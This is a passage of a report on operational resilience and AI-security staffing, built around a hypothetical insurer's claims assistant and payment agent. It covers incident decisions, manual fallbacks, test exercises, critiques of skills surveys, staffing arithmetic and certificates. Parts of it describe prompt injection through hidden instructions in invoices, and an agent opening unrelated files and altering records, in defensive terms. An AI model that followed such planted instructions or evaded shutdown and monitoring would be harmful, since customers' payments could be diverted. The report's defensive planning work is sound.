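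Even if Burke's ten-hour figure applies only to the worst flaws, it makes installing security updates only once a week look dangerous. Suppose the insurer installs updates at 10 p.m. every Sunday, and a supplier announces a serious flaw at 9 a.m. on Monday. The flaw stays open for 157 hours, so an attacker who needs ten hours to exploit it has another 147 to get in.

The insurer can install an emergency update at once or take the affected service offline until it has tested the update. Both options may interrupt the service, and a faulty update could do so for longer than planned. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept a higher risk of brief outages in internet-connected services so that staff can apply updates faster. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends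 automatic updates where they would have little effect on operations. At the insurer, that could cover staff laptops but probably not the payment system.

Managers also have less time to consult one another during an attack. In June and July 2026, APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets and financial services, discussed this with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Participants wanted boards to decide matters such as who can order a shutdown, what to recover first and how to communicate before a crisis begins. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) suggests treating any key decision that managers would first debate during an incident as a priority gap. The paper collects participants' opinions and does not measure whether firms that decide in advance recover faster, but the hours OpenAI lost on 19 July make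 the advice plausible.

The insurer has already decided who may switch off the payment agent. It should also decide who may take the customer website offline, how much it will pay out on urgent claims without the usual checks, and who speaks to the press. These decisions will be of little use outside office hours unless someone is on duty to carry them out.

### Working without the AI

The insurer's fallback should state how much work people can do by hand, because "staff will process claims manually" could mean almost anything.

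With the claims assistant running, 50 handlers settle about 40 claims each a day, or 10,000 a week in total. Suppose a trial shows that they manage only 28 each a day without its scores. The insurer would then settle 7,000 claims a week, and 3,000 would join a backlog. Once the assistant was running again, overtime might raise output to 11,000 a week, so the backlog from each week without it would take three weeks to clear. Handlers should begin with customers who have no habitable home or are waiting for money to pay for treatment, and leave less urgent claims, such as those for lost phones, until later.

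Suppose the insurer can find eight trained people to take over the payment agent's work. At six minutes per change, they can prepare 640 changes in an eight-hour day, compared with the agent's 1,000. They should start with customers who have a claim payment due that week. Some refunds will be late, and the insurer should tell the affected customers when to expect them.

After a wider attack, the order in which systems return also matters. Staff logins and activity logs come first, because without them nobody can tell who is doing what. The customer database and payment system come next, then the claims assistant, and finally the payment agent. The claims department may want the payment agent back sooner because of the backlog, but if it restarts before the logs are working, it could repeat the original failure without anyone noticing.

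A second supplier can help if the first one fails, provided it doesn't depend on the same language model or cloud host. Participants in the Australian roundtables warned that such shared dependencies can turn one company's failure into a sector-wide disruption. The insurer would also need to test the second claims assistant on its own claims beforehand, since a score of 70 from one product may mean the same as 55 from the other. A standby is less attractive for the payment agent, because connecting an unfamiliar agent to customers' bank details during a crisis is riskier than paying people to do the work slowly.

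### Testing the plan

The Five Eyes security agencies, from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urge organisations to test their response plans in advance (Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*). Having managers talk through a plan in a meeting is a reasonable start, but it won't uncover practical problems, such as an expired password on the duty manager's account.

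The insurer could run its exercise on a Saturday morning. The organisers tell the duty manager that the agent is opening unrelated files, and they ban everyone from calling Stead or Lowe for the first two hours. A test copy of the customer database contains 12 changes that the organisers have planted. The insurer sets the pass criteria beforehand:

- The duty manager disables the agent within 10 minutes, without the supplier's help.
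- Within 15 minutes, every connected system refuses the agent's old credentials.
- Within an hour, the team has saved the logs and recorded the model's version.
- Within two hours, somebody has classified the incident and drafted the first notice to the regulator, including what the insurer doesn't yet know.
- Within four hours, staff have found all 12 planted changes and reversed them without undoing anyone else's work.
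- On Monday, handlers settle at least 1,400 claims without the assistant, and a check of 100 finds no more errors than usual.
- Nobody restarts the agent without Lowe's approval.

The claims trial will make about 600 customers wait longer than usual. The insurer can reduce the disruption by choosing a quiet week or testing ten handlers instead of all 50, although a small trial won't show whether the phone lines can cope. If staff find only nine of the 12 planted changes, the insurer should treat that as a failure even if every other result is good, because in a real incident each missed change could send a customer's next claim payment to a fraudster. It should then find out why the logs didn't reveal the missed changes and repeat that part of the exercise within a month.

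## How large the AI security skills gap is

To pass that exercise, the insurer needs staff who can read an agent's logs, cut off its access and judge when it is safe to restart. Security professionals widely report that such skills are scarce, and many organisations probably lack them. But the best-known surveys don't measure how many more people with AI security skills are needed, and some of their most quoted figures mean less than they appear to.

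### Four different shortages

An organisation can be short of security staff in general, of security staff who understand AI, of AI staff who understand security, or of managers and auditors who can question both groups. At the insurer, each shortage would cause a different problem:

- *Security staff in general.* Three people are doing the work of five, so nobody installs Monday's emergency update until Wednesday.
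- *Security staff who understand AI.* The team scans a repair invoice for viruses but doesn't look for instructions aimed at the payment agent.
- *AI staff who understand security.* A developer gives the agent an administrator's account because that is the quickest way to get it working.
- *Managers and auditors who can question both.* The supplier reports 50 test runs without a failure, and Peter Lowe doesn't realise that the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

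Hiring two more general analysts would get the update installed but leave the other three problems as they were.

Most surveys cover security staff and their managers, so they reveal little about AI developers or auditors. The evidence on managers and auditors is thin. It includes APRA's findings and PwC's survey, in which 44% of security chiefs saw a lack of oversight skills as a barrier to using more autonomous agents.

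### What the main surveys found

#### ISC2

ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people online for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). All were responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces, and 95% reported at least one skills need in their team, up from 90% the year before. That figure includes minor needs, so the share reporting critical or significant needs is more informative. It was 59%, up from 44%. ISC2 doesn't print the exact questions, so it is unclear how respondents were meant to tell significant needs from lesser ones.

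Respondents most often named AI skills as a pressing need (41%), followed by cloud security (36%). But "AI skills" here includes much more than protecting AI systems. When ISC2 asked which AI skills the profession needs, 42% chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, which falls under Defend in NIST's draft profile, and 35% chose defending AI models from attack, which falls under Secure. The 41% combines the two, so it doesn't show how many teams lack somebody who can test an AI agent for prompt injection.

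Until 2024, ISC2 also published an estimate of the global "workforce gap", the difference between the number of security professionals that respondents said their organisations required and the number working. The last estimate was 4.8 million people, compared with a workforce of 5.5 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025 because respondents to its last two surveys had said that critical skills were a greater need than more people. ISC2 (2025) also notes that enlarging a team won't necessarily help if the new members lack the right skills.

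The estimate had another weakness, which ISC2 did not give as a reason for dropping it. It counted the staff that respondents thought their employers ought to have, whether or not anybody intended to pay for them. Closing the gap would have required the world's security workforce to grow by 87%. Some articles still cite the estimate as millions of unfilled security jobs, but it measured perceived need rather than vacancies.

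Staffing shortages persist. In the 2025 survey, 34% of respondents said their team had the right number of people and 19% reported a significant shortage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge* (2025).

As of 4 December 2026, ISC2 does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the study, but it has released two smaller surveys this year. In June, ISC2 (2026) reported on 995 managers in six countries who were personally involved in training security teams. AI was again the most pressing skill, named by 47%. Yet 94% of the managers felt their training was keeping up with new technology or ahead of it, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% of professionals who reported a skills need. The managers were rating their own programmes, so they may have been generous. Training can also be up to date while staff are too busy to attend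 it, and 53% of the managers named time or scheduling as the main barrier.

In July, ISC2 (2026) published a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work, 63% of whom had spent more time reviewing or validating AI outputs over the previous year. This suggests that AI tools can increase the need for skilled judgement even where they save labour, although the survey left out professionals who don't use AI.

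#### SANS and GIAC

The SANS Institute trains security staff, and its affiliate GIAC certifies them. For *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (SANS, 2026), they surveyed 947 people, 56% of them in North America. The respondents were security leaders (72%), human resources staff (16%) and people with both responsibilities (12%).

The survey asked respondents which was the greater challenge for their organisation. In the published chart, which shows two options, 40% chose being unable to hire enough people and 60% chose a gap in their current team's skills. SANS's press release presents this as 60% of organisations saying that their teams lack the right skills to defend themselves. The question can't support that claim, because respondents had to name one problem as the greater even if both were small.

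A more useful question in the same survey asked how large the skills gap was. Of the respondents, 19% reported none, 35% reported a moderate gap (10% to 29% of the skills they required), and 13% reported a larger one. On this measure, about half of the organisations had at least a moderate gap.

The share of respondents choosing skills over headcount rose from 52% in 2025 to 60% in 2026, but a change in wording could explain some of the rise. SANS and GIAC describe the 2025 options as "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff", while the 2026 chart includes "unable to hire enough people". A company that couldn't recruit a cloud specialist might have chosen "not having the right staff" in 2025 but "unable to hire enough people" in 2026. SANS's press release uses the older wording for 2026, so it's unclear which version respondents saw.

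The survey's most alarming figure is that 27% of organisations reported breaches caused by skills gaps. Respondents chose this from a list of possible effects that also included delayed projects (57%) and slower incident response (47%). The survey relied on their own judgement of the cause, and almost any breach involves something that somebody failed to know or do. Establishing that a skills gap caused a breach would require showing that a better-trained team would have prevented it. SANS's press release goes further than the report by calling the breaches a "direct result" of the gaps. The figure also covers all security skills, so it is not an estimate of breaches caused by a lack of AI skills.

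#### ISACA

ISACA is an association for people who work in IT audit, risk and security. Its web page *What's the state of cybersecurity in the coming year?* describes a study of more than 1,800 professionals, though this number may date from an earlier edition. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* gives the European results for 2026, in which 56% of respondents said their organisation's security team was understaffed and 55% said it was underfunded.

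A year earlier, ISACA (2025) put the European figures at 58% and 54%, based on 740 respondents. If the 2026 sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to five percentage points between the two years, so neither change is evidence of a trend.

ISACA also reports that 35% of respondents cited insufficiently trained or skilled staff as a reason their jobs had become more stressful, but this doesn't measure how many teams lack skills. The findings most relevant to AI are that 71% of organisations had not run any incident exercise involving AI, and only 3% had mature written procedures for AI incidents. Asking what organisations have done leaves less room for opinion than asking whether a team is skilled enough. However, a capable team may have skipped the exercise because it had no time.

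### How far to trust the figures

ISC2's sample is so large that chance alone would shift its 95% figure by less than half a percentage point. A large sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer, though, and ISC2's note on its methods doesn't explain how it recruited respondents. Suppose that 80% of all security teams have a skills need, and that people in those teams are four times as likely as others to complete a survey about skills. The result would be

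(0.80 × 4) ÷ (0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 94%

There is no evidence that ISC2's respondents differed from other professionals by this much. The calculation shows only that an estimate based on 16,029 answers can be precise and still far from the true figure.

The respondents were also individuals, and 21% of them worked for organisations with at least 20,000 employees. Several could have come from the same bank, so the result does not mean 95% of organisations. Only 2% of the respondents were IT auditors, which makes the result a poor guide to skills in audit.

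Survey findings can become exaggerated as people repeat them. ISC2 found that 88% of respondents had experienced at least one significant "consequence" of a skills shortage, which could include having no time to train staff or putting inexperienced people into roles. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the same 88% had experienced a significant cybersecurity "incident", which most readers would take to mean something like a break-in.

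All three publishers benefit if employers believe that skills are scarce. ISC2 and GIAC sell certification, SANS sells training, and ISACA now offers credentials in AI audit, AI risk and AI security management, as the menu on its *Sizing up the State of Cyber* (2026) shows. Employers can buy courses and examinations to address a skills shortage, but they have to recruit to address a staff shortage. These businesses therefore benefit from the shift from measuring staff shortages to measuring skills shortages. Their figures could still be right, but the questions about what organisations have done deserve more weight from employers than those about what respondents feel they need.

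### The jump from 40% to 95%

The share of organisations reporting that regulatory directives were affecting their hiring rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026, the biggest change in the SANS and GIAC report. GIAC's marketing piece *Regulation is Reshaping the Cyber Workforce* repeats the comparison to support its argument that staff need certificates to satisfy regulators.

The report's summary labels the 95% as "significant" impact, but that figure includes 27% who described the effect as slight, leaving 68% who described it as moderate or greater. In a neighbouring question on which regulations had affected their hiring, 38% of respondents ticked "No Impact", compared with the 5% who reported no effect on the other question.

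One possible explanation is that SANS and GIAC asked about the size of the effect only if a respondent had already named a regulation. The 95% would then apply only to the other 62% of the sample, so about 59% of all organisations (0.95 × 62%) would be affected. The rise since 2025 would be 19 percentage points instead of 55.

The question may also have changed between the two years. If the 2025 survey asked for a yes or no, somebody whose company had made one small adjustment might have answered no, then ticked "slight" when the 2026 survey offered a scale. The 2026 report doesn't give the 2025 question beside the two percentages it compares, so a change in wording is plausible but unconfirmed. Some of the increase is probably real. When SANS announced the 2025 survey, it wrote of "early signs" that rules such as NIS2 and DORA were influencing hiring, and those rules have since had longer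 to take effect. An employer planning its budget shouldn't assume that regulatory pressure on hiring has more than doubled in a year.

### Job adverts, pay and government surveys

Job adverts are a useful check because employers place them when they intend to spend money. US employers advertised 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January to September 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *The cyber talent shortage?*). That was the lowest total for those months in the four years the staffing firm CyberSN has tracked. It was 26.4% lower than in 2025, an unusually strong year, and about 4% lower than in 2024.

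A severe and growing shortage of general security staff would normally produce more adverts. CyberSN earns money from hiring, so it has little reason to exaggerate the fall in adverts. But adverts are an imperfect measure of need. A company may stop advertising a job because it has lost the budget or given up hope of filling it. CyberSN also stresses in its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) that it counts postings, not people. The fall may also be limited to the US. In the UK, the security industry's revenue grew by 11% in the latest year and the number of firms by 20%, according to *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026).

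Adverts for AI security engineers, by contrast, more than tripled, but only to about 2,400, or 1% of the US total. Rob T. Lee of SANS reported finding more than 2,500 live on job platforms on a single day in March, more than CyberSN counted in nine months. His count may include duplicates, adverts from other countries or a wider range of job titles. Titles in this field are still unsettled. Poireault (2026) reports in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* that ISC2 started a coalition in October to map AI security careers.

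Counts of adverts for new specialists also leave out companies that give AI work to existing staff. SANS and GIAC found that 34% of organisations had created or filled a post for an AI security specialist, and 36% named new AI responsibilities among the main effects of AI on their teams. If the insurer asked one of its analysts to spend two days a week on the payment agent, it might have a serious skills gap without advertising a job.

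Pay should rise quickly when employers compete for scarce people. In ISC2's survey, 20% of respondents had received no pay rise over the past year, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and 20% had received more than 10%. These figures don't suggest intense competition for staff across the whole profession. But ISC2 doesn't separate people with AI skills from the rest, and doesn't compare their rises with inflation or with pay in similar jobs. A sharp rise for a few hundred AI specialists might not show up in these figures.

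Government surveys are more representative. The UK's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) combines representative surveys of organisations with interviews, job adverts and data on graduates. It distinguishes a skills gap, where people lack appropriate skills, from a skills shortage, where too few people are available for security jobs. The previous edition, *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024), found that 44% of businesses had gaps in basic technical skills. Gaps in incident management rose from 27% in 2020 to 48% in 2024. Learning People's *49% of UK businesses have a cyber security skills gap* gives the 2025 edition's figure as 49%, but it is a second-hand source from a company that sells training.

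These figures are about half of ISC2's 95%, but they concern basic skills in ordinary businesses, whereas ISC2 asked security professionals whether their team needed any skill at all. The UK survey is the better source for how many companies have a skills gap in general, because its sample represents companies. It is less useful on AI, partly because the 2025 edition covers 2024, before many companies had AI agents to protect. The government also examines AI workers separately, in its *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2026), and both surveys could easily miss a developer who can build an agent but not secure it.

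### Why employers cannot get the skills

Suppose Nina Hobbs, the insurer's CISO, wants to hire someone to test the payment agent for prompt injection. She advertises the job at €70,000 and asks for ten years' experience and three certificates. Sixty people apply, but none meets every requirement. When she drops two of the certificates and asks for three years' experience, eight people qualify, but all of them want at least €90,000. She instead hires a promising junior analyst, who leaves after fourteen months for a better-paid job.

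In a survey, Hobbs could attribute this vacancy to a lack of qualified people, a lack of budget, unrealistic requirements or poor retention. Each answer would be partly true, and her choice would probably depend on when she was asked. Surveys on the causes of vacancies therefore need careful reading.

#### Too few qualified people

In ISC2's survey, 30% of respondents attributed skills needs to being unable to find people with the right skills. This explanation is plausible for AI security because the work is so new that few people have spent years defending AI agents, whatever salary an employer offers. It is less convincing for security staff in general, because the number of job adverts is falling.

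#### Too little budget

Almost as many of ISC2's respondents, 29%, blamed a lack of money to hire enough people, and another 10% could find suitable people but not afford them. Some respondents who "cannot find" anyone may mean at the salary on offer. SANS and GIAC found a much wider difference between budget and a shortage of candidates. When they asked for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36% named budget, 21% time and only 17% a lack of qualified candidates. Part of the contrast comes from the question, because a company can also close a skills gap by spending money and time on training its own staff, without hiring anyone.

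Cuts to security teams also point to a lack of money. ISC2 found that 39% of respondents' organisations had frozen hiring over the past year and 24% had laid off security staff. Employers short of every kind of security worker would be unlikely to do this, although a company can sensibly lay off people with outdated skills while looking for an AI specialist. However, 73% of the managers in ISC2's training survey said their training budgets had risen, so money for courses may be easier to get than money for salaries.

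#### Unrealistic job requirements

When SANS and GIAC asked how security managers could help their human resources colleagues, the most common answer (56%) was to provide clearer job requirements. That suggests many adverts describe the work badly, but it doesn't show how many good candidates they turn away. ISC2 found that 44% of professionals thought AI skills were in demand, but only 27% of hiring managers were prioritising them when recruiting. Professionals may therefore be studying for jobs that employers are not yet trying to fill.

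#### Weak entry-level hiring

Employers seem to be competing for experienced people, while beginners are fairly easy to find. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 72% of respondents said mid-level, senior or expert posts were the hardest to fill, and only 4% said entry-level posts were. Senior posts took at least six months to fill at 55% of organisations, compared with 10% for entry-level posts. Companies that recruit few beginners will have few experienced staff later.

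ISACA (2025) similarly found that the share of organisations training other staff to move into security fell from 41% to 29% in a year, even though 46% of respondents said more than half of their current security staff had come from outside the field.

AI could make this worse by doing the routine work on which beginners learn. The evidence so far is mixed. In ISC2's July survey, 56% of respondents thought that AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, and 53% thought it was creating new ones. SANS and GIAC write that AI is reducing the number of security analyst roles, but the heading of the relevant chart refers only to changes in the tasks within each role. Weak entry-level hiring also explains the lack of senior security staff better than it explains the lack of AI security skills, because those skills barely existed when today's senior staff were beginners.

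#### Poor retention

ISACA found that more than half of organisations struggle to keep skilled security staff, according to ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack*. Staff commonly leave because of stress, poor pay and few chances of promotion. However, only 10% of respondents to the SANS and GIAC survey named retention as the main obstacle to closing skills gaps.

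Retention matters more to a single employer than to the profession. If Hobbs's analyst leaves the insurer for a bank, the insurer has a vacancy to fill but the bank has one fewer. Supply falls only when people leave security work altogether, and 78% of ISC2's respondents planned to stay in the field for the rest of their careers. Those plans can change, and a survey of working professionals misses most of those who have already left.

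#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few qualified people | Jobs stay empty even at the employers that pay most, and pay for these skills rises faster than for similar work | Well-paid jobs fill quickly |
| Too little budget | Jobs fill soon after employers raise the salary, and managers never get approval for many of the posts they need | Approved, well-paid jobs stay empty |
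| Unrealistic requirements | The same job fills faster with a shorter list, and the people hired do it equally well | People hired from the shorter list perform worse |
| Weak entry-level hiring | Employers that train beginners have fewer senior vacancies some years later | Those employers have just as many senior vacancies |
| Poor retention | Most vacancies replace people who left, and many of those people quit the profession | Most vacancies are new posts |

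None of the three industry surveys provides this evidence, because each collected opinions at a single point in time. A better study would follow several hundred vacancies from the day a manager first asked for the post. It would record whether the company approved the money, what requirements the advert listed, how many applicants could do the work when tested, what salary they wanted and how long the person hired stayed. For AI security, the test would have to include a practical task, such as finding a hidden instruction in an invoice, because job titles and certificates are still too new to show who can do the work. Some employers could also advertise the same job with a long and a short list of requirements, assigned at random.

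## Staffing the work

Somebody has to check next week's claims and answer the payment agent's alerts, whatever the reason Nina Hobbs's vacancy is still open. She advertised for someone with ten years' experience and three certificates, but neither requirement describes the job. It would be better to start from the tasks, work out what a person must know to do each one, and then count the hours they take.

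### From tasks to skills

Overseeing the insurer's two systems takes six kinds of skill, and very few people have all six.

*Threat modelling* means working out how an attacker could misuse a system before anyone tries. For the payment agent, somebody has to follow an invoice from the post room to the bank and ask at each step what an attacker could achieve with a hidden instruction. *Agent access control* means deciding what the agent's account may open or change, and removing access it no longer needs. *Log analysis* means using records from several systems to reconstruct what the agent did. *Evaluation and statistics* covers samples, baselines and thresholds. *Incident response* covers the work from the first alert to the restart.

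The sixth skill, *knowledge of the business process*, is the easiest to leave out of a job advert. Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), an industry group paper, lists finding out which decisions the compromised model influenced as one of the tasks after an AI incident. A security analyst can find the affected log entries, but it takes a claims handler to see that the assistant's low score for a burst pipe made no sense.

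Two public frameworks describe security work in enough detail to help with staffing. NIST maintains the US framework, NICE, named after the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education. NICE describes *work roles*, which are groups of tasks, and *competency areas*, which are bodies of knowledge and skill that cut across roles. The European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes 12 typical professional profiles. The table gives approximate matches.

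| Skill | Example at the insurer | Closest part of NICE | Closest ECSF profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Tracing what a hidden line in an invoice could do | AI Security competency area; Cybersecurity Architecture role | Cybersecurity Architect; Penetration Tester |
| Agent access control | Limiting the agent to the file for an open request | Access Controls competency area | Cybersecurity Implementer |
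| Log analysis | Finding every file the agent opened on Tuesday | Defensive Cybersecurity role | Cyber Incident Responder |
| Evaluation and statistics | Deciding whether eight errors in 200 claims is alarming | Data Analysis role, in part | None |
| Incident response | Revoking the agent's keys and saving its logs | Incident Response role | Cyber Incident Responder; Digital Forensics Investigator |
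| Knowledge of the business process | Recognising an absurd repair estimate | None | None |

Hobbs could base her advert on the AI Security competency area, though it is less specialised than its name suggests. In NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), it covers a learner's ability to understand AI systems and use them securely, with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. An older definition, listed on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covered securing AI against attack and containing it. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes the area as foundational and leaves more specific AI tasks to the work roles, which NIST plans to update. Hobbs could reasonably expect every member of her team to cover much of this area, but someone who covered all of it might still be unable to break into an AI agent.

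NIST released the current version of the framework, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, on 28 April 2026. It adds a work role for managing supply chain security risks, which fits whoever negotiates the contract for the payment agent.

Copying the framework into a job advert would recreate unrealistic requirements. University of the Philippines' *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category* counts 205 task, knowledge and skill statements for the Defensive Cybersecurity role and 106 for Incident Response. With the 90 in AI Security, Hobbs would have about 400 requirements, some of them duplicates. EC-Council University's *What Cybersecurity Professionals Should Know About the NICE Framework in 2026* (2026) points out that a work role is not a job title, and one job can combine several work roles. NICE also doesn't set proficiency levels, so an employer has to say how good a candidate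 must be. Hobbs might pick the ten or twelve statements that matter most and turn two of them into a practical test.

ENISA is trying to close a similar gap in the ECSF. Its *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)* page announces a revision that will add proficiency levels, with a public consultation planned for the end of 2026. Until the revision is published, employers can adapt the existing profiles themselves. *Cybersecurity Skills in the Age of AI* (Praça, Capgras and colleagues, 2024) does this for the penetration tester, who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses. It describes what AI changes under each of five headings (law, assets, risks, tools and threats). In the adapted profile, the tester also checks compliance with the AI Act, looks for weaknesses in datasets and models, and tries attacks such as data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns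 from.

Neither framework helps much with statistics, which the insurer's weekly check of claims depends on. A draft from the European standards body CEN, *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles* (2026), may eventually fill the gap. It is a counterpart to these frameworks for people who build and manage AI systems, and the skills it lists include validation and critical evaluation. CEN describes the draft as a snapshot of a field in which roles are still merging and disappearing.

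Use of the older frameworks is growing. According to ISC2 (2025), 16 EU countries have adopted the ECSF as a national standard, a guide to training or a way of classifying roles. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 56% of organisations in the SANS and GIAC workforce survey used NICE or the ECSF to define security roles, up from 46% a year earlier. Neither source compares employers that use a framework with those that don't, so it is unclear whether those that use one hire better people.

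### How many people the insurer needs

Suppose each employee has 32 productive hours a week, with the rest of a 40-hour week going on meetings, breaks and training. Checking 200 claims at six minutes each takes 20 hours. Reviewing the payment agent's proposals takes 8.3 hours a day, or about 42 hours a week. Together, the two tasks need

(20 + 42) ÷ 32 ≈ 1.9 people

Neither task requires a security specialist. The 50 claims handlers could share the 20 hours, at 24 minutes each per week, provided the risk team chooses the sample. Several approvers should split the 42 hours.

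The 1.9 people don't cover threat modelling, trimming the agent's access, reading security logs, re-testing after updates or questioning the supplier. If these tasks take 30 hours a week on average, the total rises to 92 hours, or about 2.9 people. If holidays and sickness leave employees at work for 44 weeks of the year, the insurer needs 2.9 × 52 ÷ 44, or about 3.4 people on the payroll. If it budgeted for only 1.9, the specialist work would slip first, because an overdue access review is harder to notice than a backlog of unchecked claims.

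### Nights and weekends

Covering one post day and night takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. At 32 hours per person, that requires 5.25 people, or about 6.2 after allowing for holidays and sickness. This keeps only one person on duty at a time, with nobody to help if an alert turns out to be serious.

The insurer has three ways to cover the 128 hours outside a 40-hour working week. The costs below are invented but plausible for a company of its size. They assume an analyst costs €80,000 a year to employ, before any allowance for absences.

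| Arrangement | Extra cost a year | Who sees an alert at 2 a.m. | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff on shift | €320,000 for four more people | An analyst at a desk, within minutes | Four more people to find, for shifts on which little happens |
| Own staff on call | €42,000 in allowances and call-outs | Someone at home, within about half an hour | Broken sleep, and too few people to share the rota |
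| Bought monitoring service | €96,000 | An outside analyst, within minutes | The analyst doesn't know the insurer's business and may lack permission to act |

On-call duty is the best choice for the payment agent because the agent can safely stop. If the agent misbehaved at its limit of 200 customer files an hour, it could open about 100 files in the half hour before somebody logged in. If the payment system suspends the agent whenever an alert goes unanswered for ten minutes, the number falls to about 33. The insurer already has a duty operations manager who can switch the agent off, so the person on call investigates and deals with anything that switching it off doesn't fix.

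The rota needs about six people. With three, each would be on call every third week, and someone who was up at two in the morning can't be expected at a desk by nine. The insurer could include an engineer from the technology department and a payments manager on the rota, and give each of them a page of instructions and a practice run.

Buying a monitoring service makes more sense if the insurer also wants its email, laptops and website monitored overnight, since the same fee covers them all. Staff on shift are worth the money where switching the AI off is dangerous. A hospital that relies on AI to flag bleeding in brain scans, or a power company that uses it to balance loads, may need someone awake who can keep operations running without it.

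### Where the skills can come from

The insurer can retrain security staff, teach security to AI engineers, hire, share a specialist with another company or outsource the work. The times and costs in this table are again rough assumptions, not survey findings.

| Option | Time until useful | First-year cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a security analyst | About four months, at two days a week | €19,000 in fees and paid time | The analyst's usual work during training; probably statistics |
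| Teach security to an AI engineer | Four to six months | About the same | Incident experience; independence, if engineers check their own systems |
| Hire a specialist | Six to twelve months | €130,000 in salary, employer's costs and a recruiter's fee | Knowledge of the business; the post itself, if the specialist leaves |
| Share a specialist, one day a week | Two to four months | €23,000 | The other four days; any day when both companies need help |
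| Buy 30 days of testing | One to three months | €45,000 | Daily monitoring and every decision |

The main obstacle to retraining is time. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 60% of respondents named workload as the greatest barrier to training. The 200 hours included in the €19,000 figure are more than six weeks of one analyst's productive time. If nobody takes over the analyst's work, either the course or the weekly updates will suffer. Hobbs should therefore pay for temporary cover as well. Retraining would still cost far less than hiring a new specialist.

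Teaching security to AI engineers suits organisations that build their own systems. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that people who attack AI systems to test them need to understand both security and the internals of machine learning, and AI engineers already know the machine learning, which takes longer to learn. The insurer bought both of its systems, so it may have no AI engineers to teach.

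Hiring brings in experience the insurer can't easily develop itself, but competition for specialists is growing. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) found that 28.5% of cybersecurity job adverts in the G7 countries asked for AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, twice the share a year earlier. Cisco published the report for the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies that studies technology jobs. Some employers may have just added "AI" to an old advert, but candidates who have the skills can now choose among more jobs. If a specialist takes six months to recruit and leaves after 14, as Hobbs's analyst did, the post is empty 30% of the time.

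Sharing a specialist works best between companies in the same group. Two rival insurers would have to agree on confidentiality and on who gets the specialist first during an attack. If an attack hit software that both use, both would need the specialist at the same time.

For the insurer, a mixture of options makes more sense than any single one. It could retrain one analyst to look after agent access and logs, buy 30 days of specialist testing a year and put its own staff on call. On these figures, that would cost €106,000, which is less than the cost of one new specialist. The insurer will need to have a deputy in place before the analyst first goes on holiday.

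### Duties that have to stay inside

Outsourcing moves the work but leaves the accountability where it was. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when a supplier carries them out, and under the GDPR the insurer answers for customer data that it hands to a contractor. Four duties should therefore stay with the insurer's own people:

- The board and Peter Lowe keep the decisions already assigned to them, from the loss limit to restarts.
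- Somebody on the staff can always stop the agent without the supplier's help. An outside monitoring service may have this power too, but not instead.
- The insurer classifies incidents and answers to regulators and customers. A law firm can draft the notice.
- Somebody on the staff understands enough to tell whether a supplier's work is any good.

Companies give up the last duty most easily. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT practitioners. It found that 69% of their organisations carried out AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers, up from 57% a year earlier, yet 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27%. Some organisations evidently do both, and Bromiley suspects that their assessments are mostly form-filling. If the insurer's testing firm reports that it tried 300 prompt injections and none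 worked, Hobbs's analyst should be able to ask what the injections were, choose ten more and watch them run.

### Training and certificates

Many employers trust certificates. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 64% of organisations used them to validate skills, while 49% tested candidates' skills when hiring. These figures measure employers' confidence, not how well the people they hired performed.

These are the certificates an applicant for AI security or governance work is most likely to list.

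| Certificate | What it tests | Most useful at the insurer for |
|---|---|---|
| SecAI+, from the IT trade body CompTIA | AI concepts, controls for securing AI systems, use of AI in security work, and governance | A security analyst |
| Advanced in AI Security Management, from ISACA | Running an AI security programme, AI risk, and AI technologies and controls | Nina Hobbs or her deputy |
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques | An internal auditor |
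| AI Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP | Laws and standards for AI, and how to govern its development and use | A compliance officer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor, from various training companies | Auditing an organisation's AI management against an international standard | An internal auditor or outside assessor |

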